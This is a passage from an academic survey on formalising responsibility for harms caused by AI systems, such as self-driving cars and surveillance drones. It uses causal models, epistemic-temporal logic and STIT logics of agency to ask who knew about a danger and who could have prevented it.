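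### Beckers's objections

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) builds a definition of responsibility from actual causation and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison of probabilities. Under this definition, an agent is responsible if her action was an actual cause of the outcome and she believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never stated this definition themselves, and Beckers rejects it.

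Two of his objections concern causation. In one example, a man loads a second man's gun, but the second man does not shoot, so a third man shoots the prisoner instead. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes loading the unused gun part of a cause of the death. In the other example, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The same definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the outcome depends on him alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can answer these objections fairly easily, since they allow other counterfactual definitions of causation.

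A third objection is harder to answer. Suppose each of the ten members of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. None of them believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so on this account nobody is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each may deserve little blame for the collapse of the stocks, although the group as a whole has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1.

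Under an earlier account by Braham and van Hees, an agent is instead responsible only if she could have made it less likely that she would *cause* the outcome. Beckers objects with an example in which a bomb is connected to two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. If the assassin turns on the second switch, the explosion becomes certain, but because of the wiring, the probability that his own choice causes it falls from 60% to 40%. Braham and van Hees's condition would therefore excuse him for turning on the switch, even though doing so made the explosion more likely.

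### Beckers's definition

Beckers therefore puts the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it to break ties. An agent who does a is responsible for an outcome o if two conditions hold:

- **Causal condition:** a caused o.
- **Epistemic condition:** the agent had an alternative a′ for which, according to her beliefs, either P(o if a) > P(o if a′), or these are equal and P(a causes o) > P(a′ causes o).

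Beckers's test for causation starts from sets of actual facts that guarantee an outcome. A fact is a direct cause if it belongs to such a set and the set would no longer guarantee the outcome without it. Direct causes can form a chain. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or part of it. All the gang members who shot pass this test. Loading the unused gun fails it because loading could contribute only together with a shot that nobody fired.

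He also defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 if the agent is not responsible, and otherwise

[P(o if a) − P(o if a\*)] + α × max(0, P(a causes o) − P(a\* causes o)).

Here a\* is the action least likely to lead to the outcome or, if several actions tie, the one among them least likely to cause it. Beckers does not specify a value for the weight α.

Suppose the designer's beliefs match the invented probabilities and the pedestrian was hard to detect. The designer is responsible because skipping the tests caused the collision and she believed that completing them would reduce the risk. She believed that skipping them would cause a collision with probability 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015, and that completing them would never cause one. With α = 1, her degree of responsibility is 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.03. If the pedestrian was almost impossible to detect, the causal condition fails and her degree of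 responsibility is 0, although her blameworthiness is still 0.012.

The manager who would have released the system anyway makes a bigger difference. If the designer was certain of this, she believed that the risk was 0.02 whether or not she approved the release, so her approval has a blameworthiness of 0. She is still responsible under Beckers's definition, because approving the release, unlike refusing, could cause a collision. This seems right, since "somebody else would have signed it" is a poor excuse. But her degree of responsibility is 0.02 × α, so it depends entirely on the weight α, which nobody has justified.

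Beckers leaves out cost because he regards responsibility as weaker than blame. His definition also covers only part of tracing. His general scheme requires the agent to believe that she could have avoided *being responsible*, which is close to understanding her own moral position. His final definition, however, requires beliefs only about outcomes and causes. A designer who thinks every crash is the driver's responsibility could therefore satisfy it.

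### Changing only the designer's beliefs

Now keep the facts fixed. The designer skipped the tests, the pedestrian was hard to detect, and the car hit the pedestrian. Only her beliefs about the risk differ between the rows:

| Believed risk without tests | Believed risk with tests | Blameworthiness | Responsible (Beckers)? | Degree, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.076 | Yes | 0.190 |
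| 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.012 | Yes | 0.030 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | Yes | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 0 |

The designer in the last row is certain that night tests are useless. She is wrong, and the collision happened because she skipped them. But if we use the designers' own beliefs, she gets no blame under either definition, and the designer who worried too much gets the most.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes set aside the agent's own beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may think an accident is unlikely. A doctor may honestly believe a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings he had received. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had, and their definition allows whichever probabilities seem most appropriate. Beckers's introduction describes someone who "should have been able to foresee" the possible result, but his formal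 definition uses the agent's actual beliefs.

### What a competent designer would have foreseen

An investigator can calculate blameworthiness twice, once with the designer's beliefs and once with those of a competent designer. If a competent designer would put the risks at 0.02 and 0.005, the confident designer in the last row has a blameworthiness of 0 by her own beliefs and 0.012 by the competent designer's. A designer with 0.012 in both calculations knew about the risk and took it. If both results are 0, the harm was probably an accident that no one in her position could have expected.

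Similarly, Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that recklessness in UK law now requires awareness of the risk, while negligence includes an objective element. The two tests are hard to separate in practice, because a denial of awareness becomes harder to believe as the danger becomes more obvious. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) also distinguishes actual knowledge of the facts from a duty to understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences.

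Someone still has to decide what a competent designer would believe. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that developers should be treated as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. If the driving system learned from recordings that included near misses with pedestrians at night, its designer could not claim to be unaware of that risk.

Skipping the tests also kept the designer from learning how large the risk was. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Another way to represent this is to add an earlier choice to the model. Suppose she could have read a free report on night driving. She thought there was a 10% chance that it would reveal a risk of 0.02 and persuade her to run the tests, and otherwise expected a risk of 0.005. Not reading it gave a risk of

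0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0065,

compared with 0.005 if she read it. Her blameworthiness for not reading it is 0.0015, so some blame traces back to that decision, much as Dan's traces back to his drinking. But if she was certain that the report was worthless, the result is 0 again. Adding still earlier choices only moves the problem back, and at some point the model needs a standard.

A standard also helps when knowledge is spread across a company. Suppose a tester knew that the risk was 0.02, but the designer who approved the release believed it was 0.005 whichever choice she made. Judged by her own beliefs, the designer is not responsible, and neither is the tester, who did not release anything. Under the standard, the designer is responsible if a competent designer would have asked the tester.

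Many people seem to judge developers by such a standard. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 159 participants read about an AI that hacked a bank. In one version, the developer had discovered the danger in testing and released the AI anyway, and in the other, the developer had not tested it properly. Participants rated the first developer's ability to foresee the harm at 80.8 out of 100 and the second's at 61.7, but the blame ratings, 77.8 and 82.2, did not differ significantly. The comparison is confounded because the user ordered the hack in the first version and only asked for money in the second.

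### Sharing responsibility with other people and machines

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers AI systems that ask a human for help when they are unsure. It assigns responsibility for each error by comparing it with what the human would have done alone. If the human would have been right, the AI and whoever designed its mechanism for flagging difficult cases are responsible. If the human would have made the same error, the human is responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not.

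Qi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using a stronger neural network in place of the doctor and a weaker one as the AI. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The designer therefore shares responsibility for 156 errors, although better flagging would have prevented fewer than half of them. Qi and colleagues accept this because they think an AI should always consider asking for help. That is a good reason to criticise the design, but it does little to justify tracing the 83 inevitable, unflagged errors to it. It is also hard to see why the doctor should be responsible for the two flagged errors if they were beyond human ability.

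In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead divide responsibility according to how much each agent's strategy adds to the probability of harm, averaged over the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose the designer skips the tests and the driver never pays attention, so the risk of a collision is 0.1. The designer's share is 0.0375 and the driver's is 0.0625. The driver's share is larger because attention would prevent every collision, while the tests would prevent only three quarters of them. The method ignores what either of them knew. It also assumes that the driver could have stayed attentive, which is doubtful for people who only monitor automation.

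*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) separates duty, breach, causation and harm for groups of AI agents and robots. Its software can report that an agent breached a duty but that the breach changed nothing, which correctly describes the skipped tests when the pedestrian was almost impossible to detect. It represents an omission, such as a halt command that nobody sent, as a separate variable. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, the software never assigned blame, whereas language models used as judges always did, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The correct answers in the simulations come from the same theory of causation that the software uses, so these results are better evidence that the software applies the theory correctly than that the theory is right.

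Du and Chen replace foresight with written duties, which an investigator can check without guessing at anyone's beliefs. But the verdict on culpability depends heavily on which duties are chosen. When they changed only the standard and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. The software also uses only recorded messages, so it would miss a designer's decision to skip night tests unless someone had recorded it.

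### Who chooses the variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of cost variables depends partly on the modeller. The designer's blameworthiness also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose she could also have cancelled the release, at a cost of €40 million. N must now be above €40 million, and if it is €50 million, her blameworthiness relative to testing rises from 0.012 to 0.0144. This increase comes from adding an option that she might never have considered. If N is more than about €154 million, cancelling becomes the alternative that determines her blameworthiness.

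The same option has a larger effect on Beckers's verdict. Even a designer who completed every test becomes responsible for a collision with a pedestrian who was almost impossible to detect, because she released the car knowing that the risk was 0.005 instead of 0. The yes-or-no verdict is now the same for her and the designer who skipped the tests, although with α = 1 her degree is 0.01 and the other designer's is 0.04.

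*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* discusses the "grain problem", which is how finely to describe causes and effects. Suppose the company releases the system in many similar towns and the outcome is "at least one collision". Skipping the tests raises the probability of that outcome by 0.015 in one town and by 0.47 across 100 towns. Across 1,000 towns, the increase is only 0.007, because a collision somewhere is almost certain even with the tests. The designer's blameworthiness nearly disappears, although the expected number of collisions rises from 5 to 20. For a large fleet, it would be better to model each collision separately or to use the number of collisions as the outcome.

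A manufacturer that builds the model can therefore strongly influence the result. Investigators should probably settle on the variables and alternatives before calculating anything, then report whether the verdict changes under other reasonable choices.

### When the system learns after release

The equation for D assumes that the system stays as it was at release, but a system that keeps learning may change. Ashton discusses harmful behaviour that an algorithm learned without being told to. He suggests that if the behaviour was foreseeable, that might be enough to make the algorithm's owner negligent, but not guilty of a crime that requires intent.

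Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow an agent to be uncertain about the equations as well as the values of the variables, so the designer's beliefs can cover several future versions of the car. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tested car learns from impatient drivers to ignore faint shapes, which raises the risk to 0.05. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095,

almost twice what a designer would expect if she assumed that nothing would change. Whether she should have expected it depends on what competent designers knew about such learning at the time.

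The designer also has decisions to make after the release. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) proposes applying reasonable foreseeability to an AI system's whole lifecycle. Suppose the coming year's risk, estimated from the car's logs, is 0.05, and restoring the old version would reduce it to 0.005. Leaving the new version in place then adds 0.045, three times the risk added by skipping the tests. A collision may then trace back to the person who saw the logs and did nothing, even if that person is not the original designer. A model of this needs a separate variable for each decision and for what people knew when they made it. Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research.

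### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Suppose the pedestrian was carrying a large mirror that hid him from the car's camera. No competent designer would have predicted that, but she could have predicted that the car would hit someone it failed to see at night. By Fischer and Tognazzini's reply about Jeff, that would be enough. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, allows that finding the right description may help but thinks tracing still faces difficulties. According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, legal critics have a similar worry, because almost any consequence can seem foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on its description. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that AI failures are foreseeable as a class and that this helps establish a duty of care, but argues that this foreseeability does not determine how to divide the fault.

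The causal model can describe the event generally when assessing foresight and specifically when assessing causation. The probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005 cover every kind of night-time encounter, while the causal condition concerns the man with the mirror. If a car that had passed the night tests would have stopped for him, the designer can be responsible even without having imagined a mirror. If the mirror would have led that car to hit him too, skipping the tests did not cause the collision.

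This suggests that the description should cover only the risk that the missing precaution was meant to reduce. "Somebody will get hurt" is too broad, since every car designer can foresee that.

The limit is necessary because a harm can depend on a design decision by coincidence. Completing the tests might have delayed the release by a month, and the man with the mirror would then have crossed an empty road. In that sense the collision depended on skipping the tests, even if they would not have helped the car detect him. Whoever wrote the equations left out the delay, and so decided that it doesn't count.

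## What someone knew and when: epistemic and temporal logic

In a causal model, an investigator has to supply the designer's beliefs as numbers. Epistemic logic instead derives what a person knows from what she could observe, and temporal logic adds when she could observe it. Together they can represent a common problem in partly automated cars, where the driver finds out that something is wrong only when it is too late to act.

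### Two runs that look the same

Suppose a car is steering and braking for itself when a cyclist comes into view. The driver can see the cyclist, but she cannot tell whether the car has detected him. A *run* is one complete course of events, and this invented model has two:

| Moment | Run A: the car has detected the cyclist | Run B: the car has missed the cyclist | Can the driver tell the runs apart? | Can she still prevent a collision? |
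|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives on | Drives on | No | Yes |
| 2 | Brakes just in time | Drives on | Yes | No |
| 3 | Follows the cyclist | Hits the cyclist | Yes | No |

At moment 2 the driver notices whether the car is braking. In run B she notices that it isn't, but by the time her foot reaches the pedal, the car can no longer stop.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply this kind of model to people who supervise machines. At every moment a person has a *local state*, which contains all the information available to her. She cannot distinguish two moments, in the same run or in different runs, if her local state is the same in both. Her possible worlds are the moments she cannot distinguish from the present one, and she knows whatever is true in all of them.

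Let r be "the car could still hit the cyclist". In this model a car that has detected a cyclist always brakes, so r is false throughout run A. It is true at moments 1 and 2 of run B. The driver does not know r at moment 1 of run B, because run A looks the same to her and r is false there, but she knows it at moment 2.

### Tracing as a formula

As an illustration, one could write part of the tracing condition like this:

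G(harm → Once(K_x r ∧ A_x)), for some person x.

As before, G means "at every moment" and K_x means "x knows that". "Once" means "now or at some earlier moment", and A_x means that x has an action that would prevent the harm. The formula means that whenever harm occurs, somebody, at that moment or earlier, both knew that the system could cause it and was able to prevent it.

Run A contains no harm, so it satisfies the formula automatically. In run B, the driver can prevent the collision at moment 1 but does not know about the danger. At moment 2 she knows about the danger but can no longer prevent the collision. She never has the knowledge and the ability at the same moment, so if she is the only person in the model, the formula is false.

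The car could have a green light that comes on when it detects a cyclist. If the driver sees a cyclist and the light stays dark, she knows r at moment 1, while she can still brake, and the formula becomes true. A light that comes on when the car misses a cyclist would not work, because the car would have to detect the cyclist it had missed.

If the driver ignores the light, the car still hits the cyclist, but the harm can now be traced to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the formula by giving drivers more to watch instead of making the car better at detecting cyclists.

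The result also depends on which runs the model includes. In a third run, the car might miss this cyclist but detect another one on the pavement, so the light would come on anyway. The driver could not tell this run from run A, so the formula would be false again. Moses and Shamo make a similar point about a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light is not fully reliable, a driver who sees it off cannot tell whether there is enough fluid or the light is broken.

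Extending the model back in time has the opposite effect. Suppose it begins with the car's release, when both runs are still possible. An engineer who knows that the car sometimes misses cyclists knows r at that moment, and she could hold the car back. The formula is then true with or without the light, as it would be for almost any product whose makers know it is imperfect. To avoid this, r has to describe a more specific danger, such as a camera that misses cyclists at dusk.

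Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept someone who was only *in a position to* understand the system. We can represent this by replacing "x knows r" with "x could have taken an action after which x would have known r". Suppose the car has no green light, but its central screen can display everything the car detects. At moment 1 the driver has no time to open that display, look at it and brake, but she could have opened it at the start of the trip, so the weaker formula is true. The harm would then trace back to her decision not to open it, which seems fair only if somebody had told her that the display existed and why it mattered.

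### Knowing which action would help

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a case that exposes a weakness in the formula. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and realises that it is not slowing down. She can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on the truck's exact speed, which she does not know:

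| Truck's speed | Car slows down | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| High | No collision | Collision |
| Low | Collision | No collision |

The truck is moving slowly, the driver slows down, and they collide. She knew about the danger and had an action available that would have prevented the collision, so the formula traces the harm to her. Naumov and Tao think a court would probably not hold her responsible, because she did not know which action to take.

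Let s be "slowing down will prevent a collision" and f be "speeding up will prevent a collision". There are two things she might know:

- K(s ∨ f): she knows that one of the two will work;
- K s ∨ K f: she knows which one will work.

Only the first is true of this driver. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, an agent is blamable for an outcome if it happened and there is a *single* action that would have prevented it in every situation the agent could not distinguish from the actual one. The driver has no such action, but under a logic that left out knowledge, she would be blamable simply because a preventing action existed.

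The driver behind the cyclist has the opposite problem. At moment 1 she knows that braking would prevent a collision, because it works in both runs, but she doesn't know that she needs to brake. By Naumov and Tao's definition she is blamable even without the green light. They deliberately do not require an agent to know that the outcome will happen, since a murderer is to blame even if he never learns that the victim died. But the murderer, unlike the driver, knew that he was endangering someone. Applied to the driver, the definition amounts to a rule that she should brake for every cyclist in case the car has missed one. This might be reasonable if her job is to supervise an unreliable system, but it leaves little point in automatic braking.

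A better formula therefore requires both kinds of knowledge at the same moment:

G(harm → Once(K_x(r ∧ prevents_a))), for some person x and some action a,

where prevents_a means that the harm will not occur if x now does a. The truck case fails this test because no single action is known to work. The cyclist case fails it without the green light and passes with it.

Sometimes one party knows how a harm could be prevented, but another is in a position to act on it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) starts from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. The killer had told his psychiatrist at a university clinic that he intended to murder her. Her parents could have taken her away on holiday but did not know when. In the model, the danger peaks in either October or November, and only the university knows which. The parents are not blamable, because no single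 holiday month works in both cases. The university is blamable in a *second-order* sense, because it knew how the parents could have prevented the death. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in such a position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning.

A car manufacturer could be in the university's position. Suppose its records show that the camera misses cyclists when the sun is low, and drivers don't know this. The manufacturer then knows how a driver could prevent a collision, by taking over at sunset, but the driver does not. The second-order definition identifies who should have warned the driver, but not whether they could have done so in time.

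Individual knowledge still works better for tracing than pooled knowledge. Naumov and Tao count a group as knowing whatever follows from its members' combined information, even if they never speak to each other. If a passenger in the truck case had the truck's speed on her phone and kept quiet, she and the driver would together have "known" that speeding up would work. Pooling would also remove the responsibility gap between the weapon's programmers and its commanders from the model, so x in the formula has to be an individual.

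### Knowing why

Naumov and Tao consider only what people know before they act, because nobody should be blamed for not using knowledge that came later. Explanations, however, often come after the action. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) treat a system as explainable if the people affected know what would have changed the result. They combine temporal logic with a knowledge operator and counterfactuals, and evaluate the counterfactuals in the runs most similar to the actual one.

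In their example, a recruiter wants someone of a particular gender for a job in accounting, sales or IT. An applicant gets an offer only if both gender and job match. Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In one version of the system, she sees the recruiter's preference after the decision, so she knows that applying for sales would have got her the offer. In the other, the preference stays hidden. She cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant, so she does not know of any specific change that would have worked.

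Finkbeiner and Siber define several requirements:

| Requirement | Whenever there is no offer … |
|---|---|
| Internal | the applicant knows which different attributes of her own might have led to one |
| Weak | she knows that some different attributes might have, but perhaps not which |
| General | she knows which change might have, even if only the recruiter could make it |
| External | the recruiter knows which different attributes of the applicant might have |

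The difference between the internal and weak requirements is like the difference between knowing which action would prevent a collision and knowing only that one exists. The general requirement could help with tracing, because a driver might learn that only a decision by the manufacturer would have prevented the crash.

But a system can satisfy even the internal requirement without giving anyone more control. The applicant sees the recruiter's preference only after applying, and Finkbeiner and Siber point out that she can bring about the same outcomes in both versions. Similarly, a driver might learn from the car's log after a collision that braking a second earlier would have saved the cyclist. She would then have a full explanation of the collision, even though she could not have prevented it. The explanation may help her or the manufacturer next time, but tracing this collision depends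 on what someone knew beforehand.

Requirements like these suit *model checking*, which tests automatically whether every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies a formula. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that this is possible in principle for any system with a finite number of states. They translate each formula into a logic that can compare several runs and already has a checking procedure.

With their translation, the computation can grow as a tower of exponents, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of n, and the tower gets taller as the formula nests more knowledge and counterfactual operators. For n = 3, one level gives 8 and two levels give 256, but three levels give a number with 78 digits. Finkbeiner and Siber reply that checking formulas with only knowledge and time is already this hard in general, and that useful requirements nest only a few operators. The tracing formula has one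 knowledge operator per person, although "prevents" stands for a further comparison of runs.

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) presents a prototype tool for checking explainability requirements. An engineer can require that the person knows *some* cause of the result, without listing the possible explanations in advance. The prototype handles systems with up to several thousand states. Twelve yes-or-no variables already give 4,096 combinations, so it could check a model of one driver, one cyclist and a few warning lights, but not a realistic street.

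Their auction example also shows that explaining an outcome can conflict with privacy. The price falls until someone bids, and a bidder who sees only her own bids may lose without knowing how much earlier she should have bid. Publishing every bid would let her find out, but it would also reveal her rivals' bids. The same logic can express a privacy requirement, so an engineer can check whether a system satisfies both the explanation and privacy requirements.

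### A drone that nobody can contact

Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, models an unarmed military drone on a surveillance mission. Nobody can communicate with the drone until it lands, so knowledge about the mission is bound to arrive late. The drone must obey three norms: stay inside its area of operation, keep out of restricted zones and avoid areas where an enemy could interfere with its electronics.

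Verdiesen represents the procedures before and after the flight as a *Petri net*, in which tokens move from place to place and a step can occur only when the tokens it needs are present. In her "coloured" version, tokens can also carry data. Before the flight, staff check the map, the weather and the three norms, calculate a route and obtain approval. If something is missing, the process loops back until someone supplies it. After the flight, staff compare the drone's actual path with the norms and the planned route. They record any violations in a debriefing report, which can influence the rules for the next mission.

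The net represents the order of events, so it could support a check such as

G(flying → Once(approved)),

which means that the drone never flies without earlier approval. Verdiesen simulated the process and named software that could explore all of its reachable states, but did not carry out that verification. She calls the model a toy example.

The operator on the ground cannot tell until the drone lands whether it stayed in its area or entered a restricted zone. Any harm the drone causes in flight can therefore trace back only to something that a person knew before take-off. The net records that an officer approved the mission but not what the officer understood, so the token is the same whether the officer studied the route or signed without reading it.

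### Consequences that nobody has worked out

An epistemic model can also overstate what people understand. Suppose the dashboard shows a camera temperature of 180°F, and the driver has learned that the camera switches off above 80°C. Since 180°F is about 82°C, the camera is off in every run that fits what she has seen and learned. By the possible-worlds definition, she therefore knows that it is off, even if she has never converted the temperature. People in such a model know every logical consequence of what they know, a property called *logical omniscience*. Moses and Shamo cite the remark that a chess player with unlimited reasoning would know the result of the game after the first move.

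This is a serious objection to using the tracing formula as a check, because the formula could be true of a car whose driver had all the relevant information on her dashboard and in her manual but had never put it together. In a crash investigation, that would make the car's designers look better and the driver look worse than they should.

Memory raises a similar problem. Finkbeiner and Siber assume perfect recall, so a message that appeared for two seconds at the start of a trip still counts as known three hours later. Moses and Shamo's local states can leave out what the person has forgotten, but then the modeller has to decide what the person remembers.

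Moses and Shamo respond to the problem of omniscience with a second operator for *bounded knowledge*, which they build up in three steps:

- explicit knowledge is what the displays and alarms present;
- automatic knowledge adds conclusions that a competent operator reaches without effort, such as which of two numbers is larger;
- a single round of deductions then applies a fixed list of rules that the operator has learned.

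The driver cannot use the conclusion of one deduction as a premise in another. Suppose she has learned that the camera is off above 176°F and, separately, that the car does not detect cyclists when the camera is off. From a reading of 180°F she concludes that the camera is off, but not that the car will fail to detect cyclists. If her training had included the rule "above 176°F, the car will not detect cyclists", she would reach that conclusion in one step. Similarly, she can learn something from the green light only if she has learned in training that a dark light and a visible cyclist mean that the car has missed him.

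Bounded knowledge can be false, since a display or a rule may be wrong. Moses and Shamo call a system *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true, and *adequate* if it is sound and the operator also recognises every unacceptable state. They prove that in a sound system, anything the operator knows in the bounded sense she also knows in the possible-worlds sense. A real operator of such a system therefore cannot know anything that a perfect reasoner could not know from the same information.

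A failed possible-worlds check therefore means that no amount of training will help and the designers have to change what the operator can see. If the check passes, they still have to find out whether real people draw the conclusion.

Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones. Moses and Shamo compare a run in which the machine processes the correction with one in which it does not. The operator sees the same thing in both, so no operator, however well trained, could have recognised the danger from that screen. They add an indicator that shows the machine is ready only once it has processed the new data, and prove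 that this makes the operator's knowledge satisfactory.

The proof assumes that the operator reads the indicator correctly and draws her conclusions immediately. For the driver behind the cyclist, a one-second delay would invalidate the result. Adequacy also does not require the operator to recognise a problem in time to act. If the modeller counts run B as unacceptable only from moment 2, the driver recognises the problem at that moment, and the system is adequate although she can no longer stop.

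The larger difficulty is deciding which rules to put on the operator's list. Wang and Pinto (2023) write in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that people are considerably harder to model than machines or their surroundings, because their behaviour depends on psychological and social factors that are difficult to formalise. A manufacturer could make its car pass by assuming that drivers have learned everything in the manual. It would be better to include a rule only if most drivers in a simulator apply it in the time they would have on the road.

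### Understanding one's own responsibility

All these operators concern facts about the system and ways to prevent harm. None of these logics has an operator for the second requirement of tracing, that the same person understands their own responsibility. An engineer could add a proposition such as "others may fairly blame the driver" and write that the driver knows it, but nothing else in the model would determine when it is true. The engineer would have to decide that in advance, along with whether it is fair to expect a driver to watch a green light for hours.

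One of Naumov and Tao's axioms, *Knowledge of Fairness*, looks at first like a substitute:

B φ → K(φ → B φ),

where B φ means that the agent is blamable for φ. If an agent is blamable for a collision, the agent knew beforehand that it would be blamable if a collision happened. This follows directly from the definition. The preventing action works in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, so the agent would be blamable in any of those situations that ended in a collision.

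The axiom therefore describes what follows from having a known way to prevent harm. It doesn't require the agent to have thought about blame or to accept that blame would be fair. In a second version of the truck case, Naumov and Tao replace the driver with a self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed by radio. The car could avoid the collision by speeding up, but it slows down, so their definition makes it blamable. The axiom then implies that the car knew it would be blamable, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant more than this by understanding one's own responsibility.

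## Who could have influenced or prevented the outcome: logics of agency

The tracing formula required someone who knew about a danger and could prevent the harm, but epistemic logic doesn't model where that ability comes from. Logics of agency start with this ability and describe what each agent can bring about while others are also making choices. Many of them leave out knowledge at first. An "agent" here is anything that makes choices, so a driver and a driving program both count.

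### Seeing to it

*STIT logic* takes its name from "sees to it that". The formula [i]φ is true when agent i's present choice guarantees φ, whatever the other agents choose. A stricter "deliberative" version also requires that φ could have been false, which rules out necessary truths such as 1 + 1 = 2. A driver who brakes sees to it that the car slows down. If she doesn't slow down behind a cyclist, she doesn't see to it that the car hits him, because he might turn off the road.

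If ◇ means "it is possible that", ◇[i]φ means that i has a choice that would guarantee φ. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) describes a state of affairs as within an agent's complete control if

◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ.

An agent has complete control over φ if it can guarantee φ and can also guarantee its opposite. A passenger with an emergency stop button can guarantee that the car stops, but not that it keeps going, so she lacks complete control over whether it stops.

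Control over another agent is harder to express. The obvious formula, [h][m]φ, means that a human h sees to it that a machine m sees to it that φ, but in STIT logic it holds only if φ would be true whatever anyone did. This is because STIT logic assumes that simultaneous choices are independent, so any choice open to one agent can occur together with any choice open to another. If the human's choice guaranteed [m]φ, it would do so alongside every choice the machine could make. Each of those choices would then guarantee φ, whatever anyone else chose.

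### Influence on another agent's choice

Lorini and Sartor, in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, add operators for the consequences that one agent's choices have for another agent's *rational* choices. The human acts first and changes which option is best for the machine. In simplified form, h influences m to bring about φ if

[h] X(r → [m]φ),

and this was not going to be true anyway. X means "at the next moment", and r means that the machine chooses an option that is best by its own preferences. The machine may still have other options, so the human does not have to take away its choice.

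Suppose the car behind the cyclist ranks overtaking first, following at 10 metres second and following at 15 metres third. It always chooses the highest-ranked option that its settings permit, and a remote operator chooses the settings:

| Operator's settings | Options left, best first | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| May cross the line | Overtake, 10 metres, 15 metres | Overtakes |
| May not cross the line | 10 metres, 15 metres | Follows at 10 metres |
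| May not cross, minimum gap of 15 metres | 15 metres | Follows at 15 metres |

With the second setting, the operator influences the car to follow at 10 metres, although it could have followed at 15. She could get the same result by allowing all three options and changing the ranking. Leaving the factory settings alone is also a choice, so an operator who could have changed them influences the car as much as one who did.

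Lorini and Sartor's logic of controllability (2021) uses influence to analyse control over whether positive and negative values are realised, and then to analyse causal and normative responsibility for another agent's action. Simple versions of these ideas apply to the car. Let the positive value be the cyclist's comfort, and suppose he is comfortable with a car 15 metres behind him but not 10. The operator controls this value because the car realises it under one setting and not under another. If oncoming traffic blocks the other lane for the whole trip, she does not control whether the passenger arrives on time, since no setting would make the passenger punctual.

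The operator is causally responsible for the overtaking if she influenced the car to overtake and could have influenced it not to. Normative responsibility also requires that her influence went against a norm or value that she should have respected. If she permits crossing on an open road and the car passes safely, she may be causally responsible for something that was good for everyone, whereas permitting it before a blind bend may make her normatively responsible for the danger. Someone has to supply the list of norms and values that the logic needs to distinguish these cases.

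This account fits the tracking condition well, because influence lets human reasons affect a machine's behaviour through layers of technology. But it depends on r, which limits the formula to rational choices. If a software fault makes the car overtake when its settings forbid it, the operator's choice still counts as an influence. An engineer therefore has to show separately that the car obeys its ranking. For a learned system that may not have a stable ranking, this could be most of the engineer's work.

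Some tools for such checks exist. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* presents a version of STIT that can express social influence and makes model checking "practically feasible". Model checking is still PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take extremely long in the worst case. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) translates the decision models used to train agents by reward into STIT models, so that an engineer can check whether an agent meets its obligations. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds knowledge, belief, obligation and intention to distinguish several modes of responsibility.

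### When both must brake

Influence concerns what one agent gets another to do. Other research tests whole decision procedures to see whether every harmful outcome has at least one responsible agent. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a harm if the harm happened and, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. In a *strategic game*, where everyone chooses once and at the same time, this is also a simple definition of blameworthiness.

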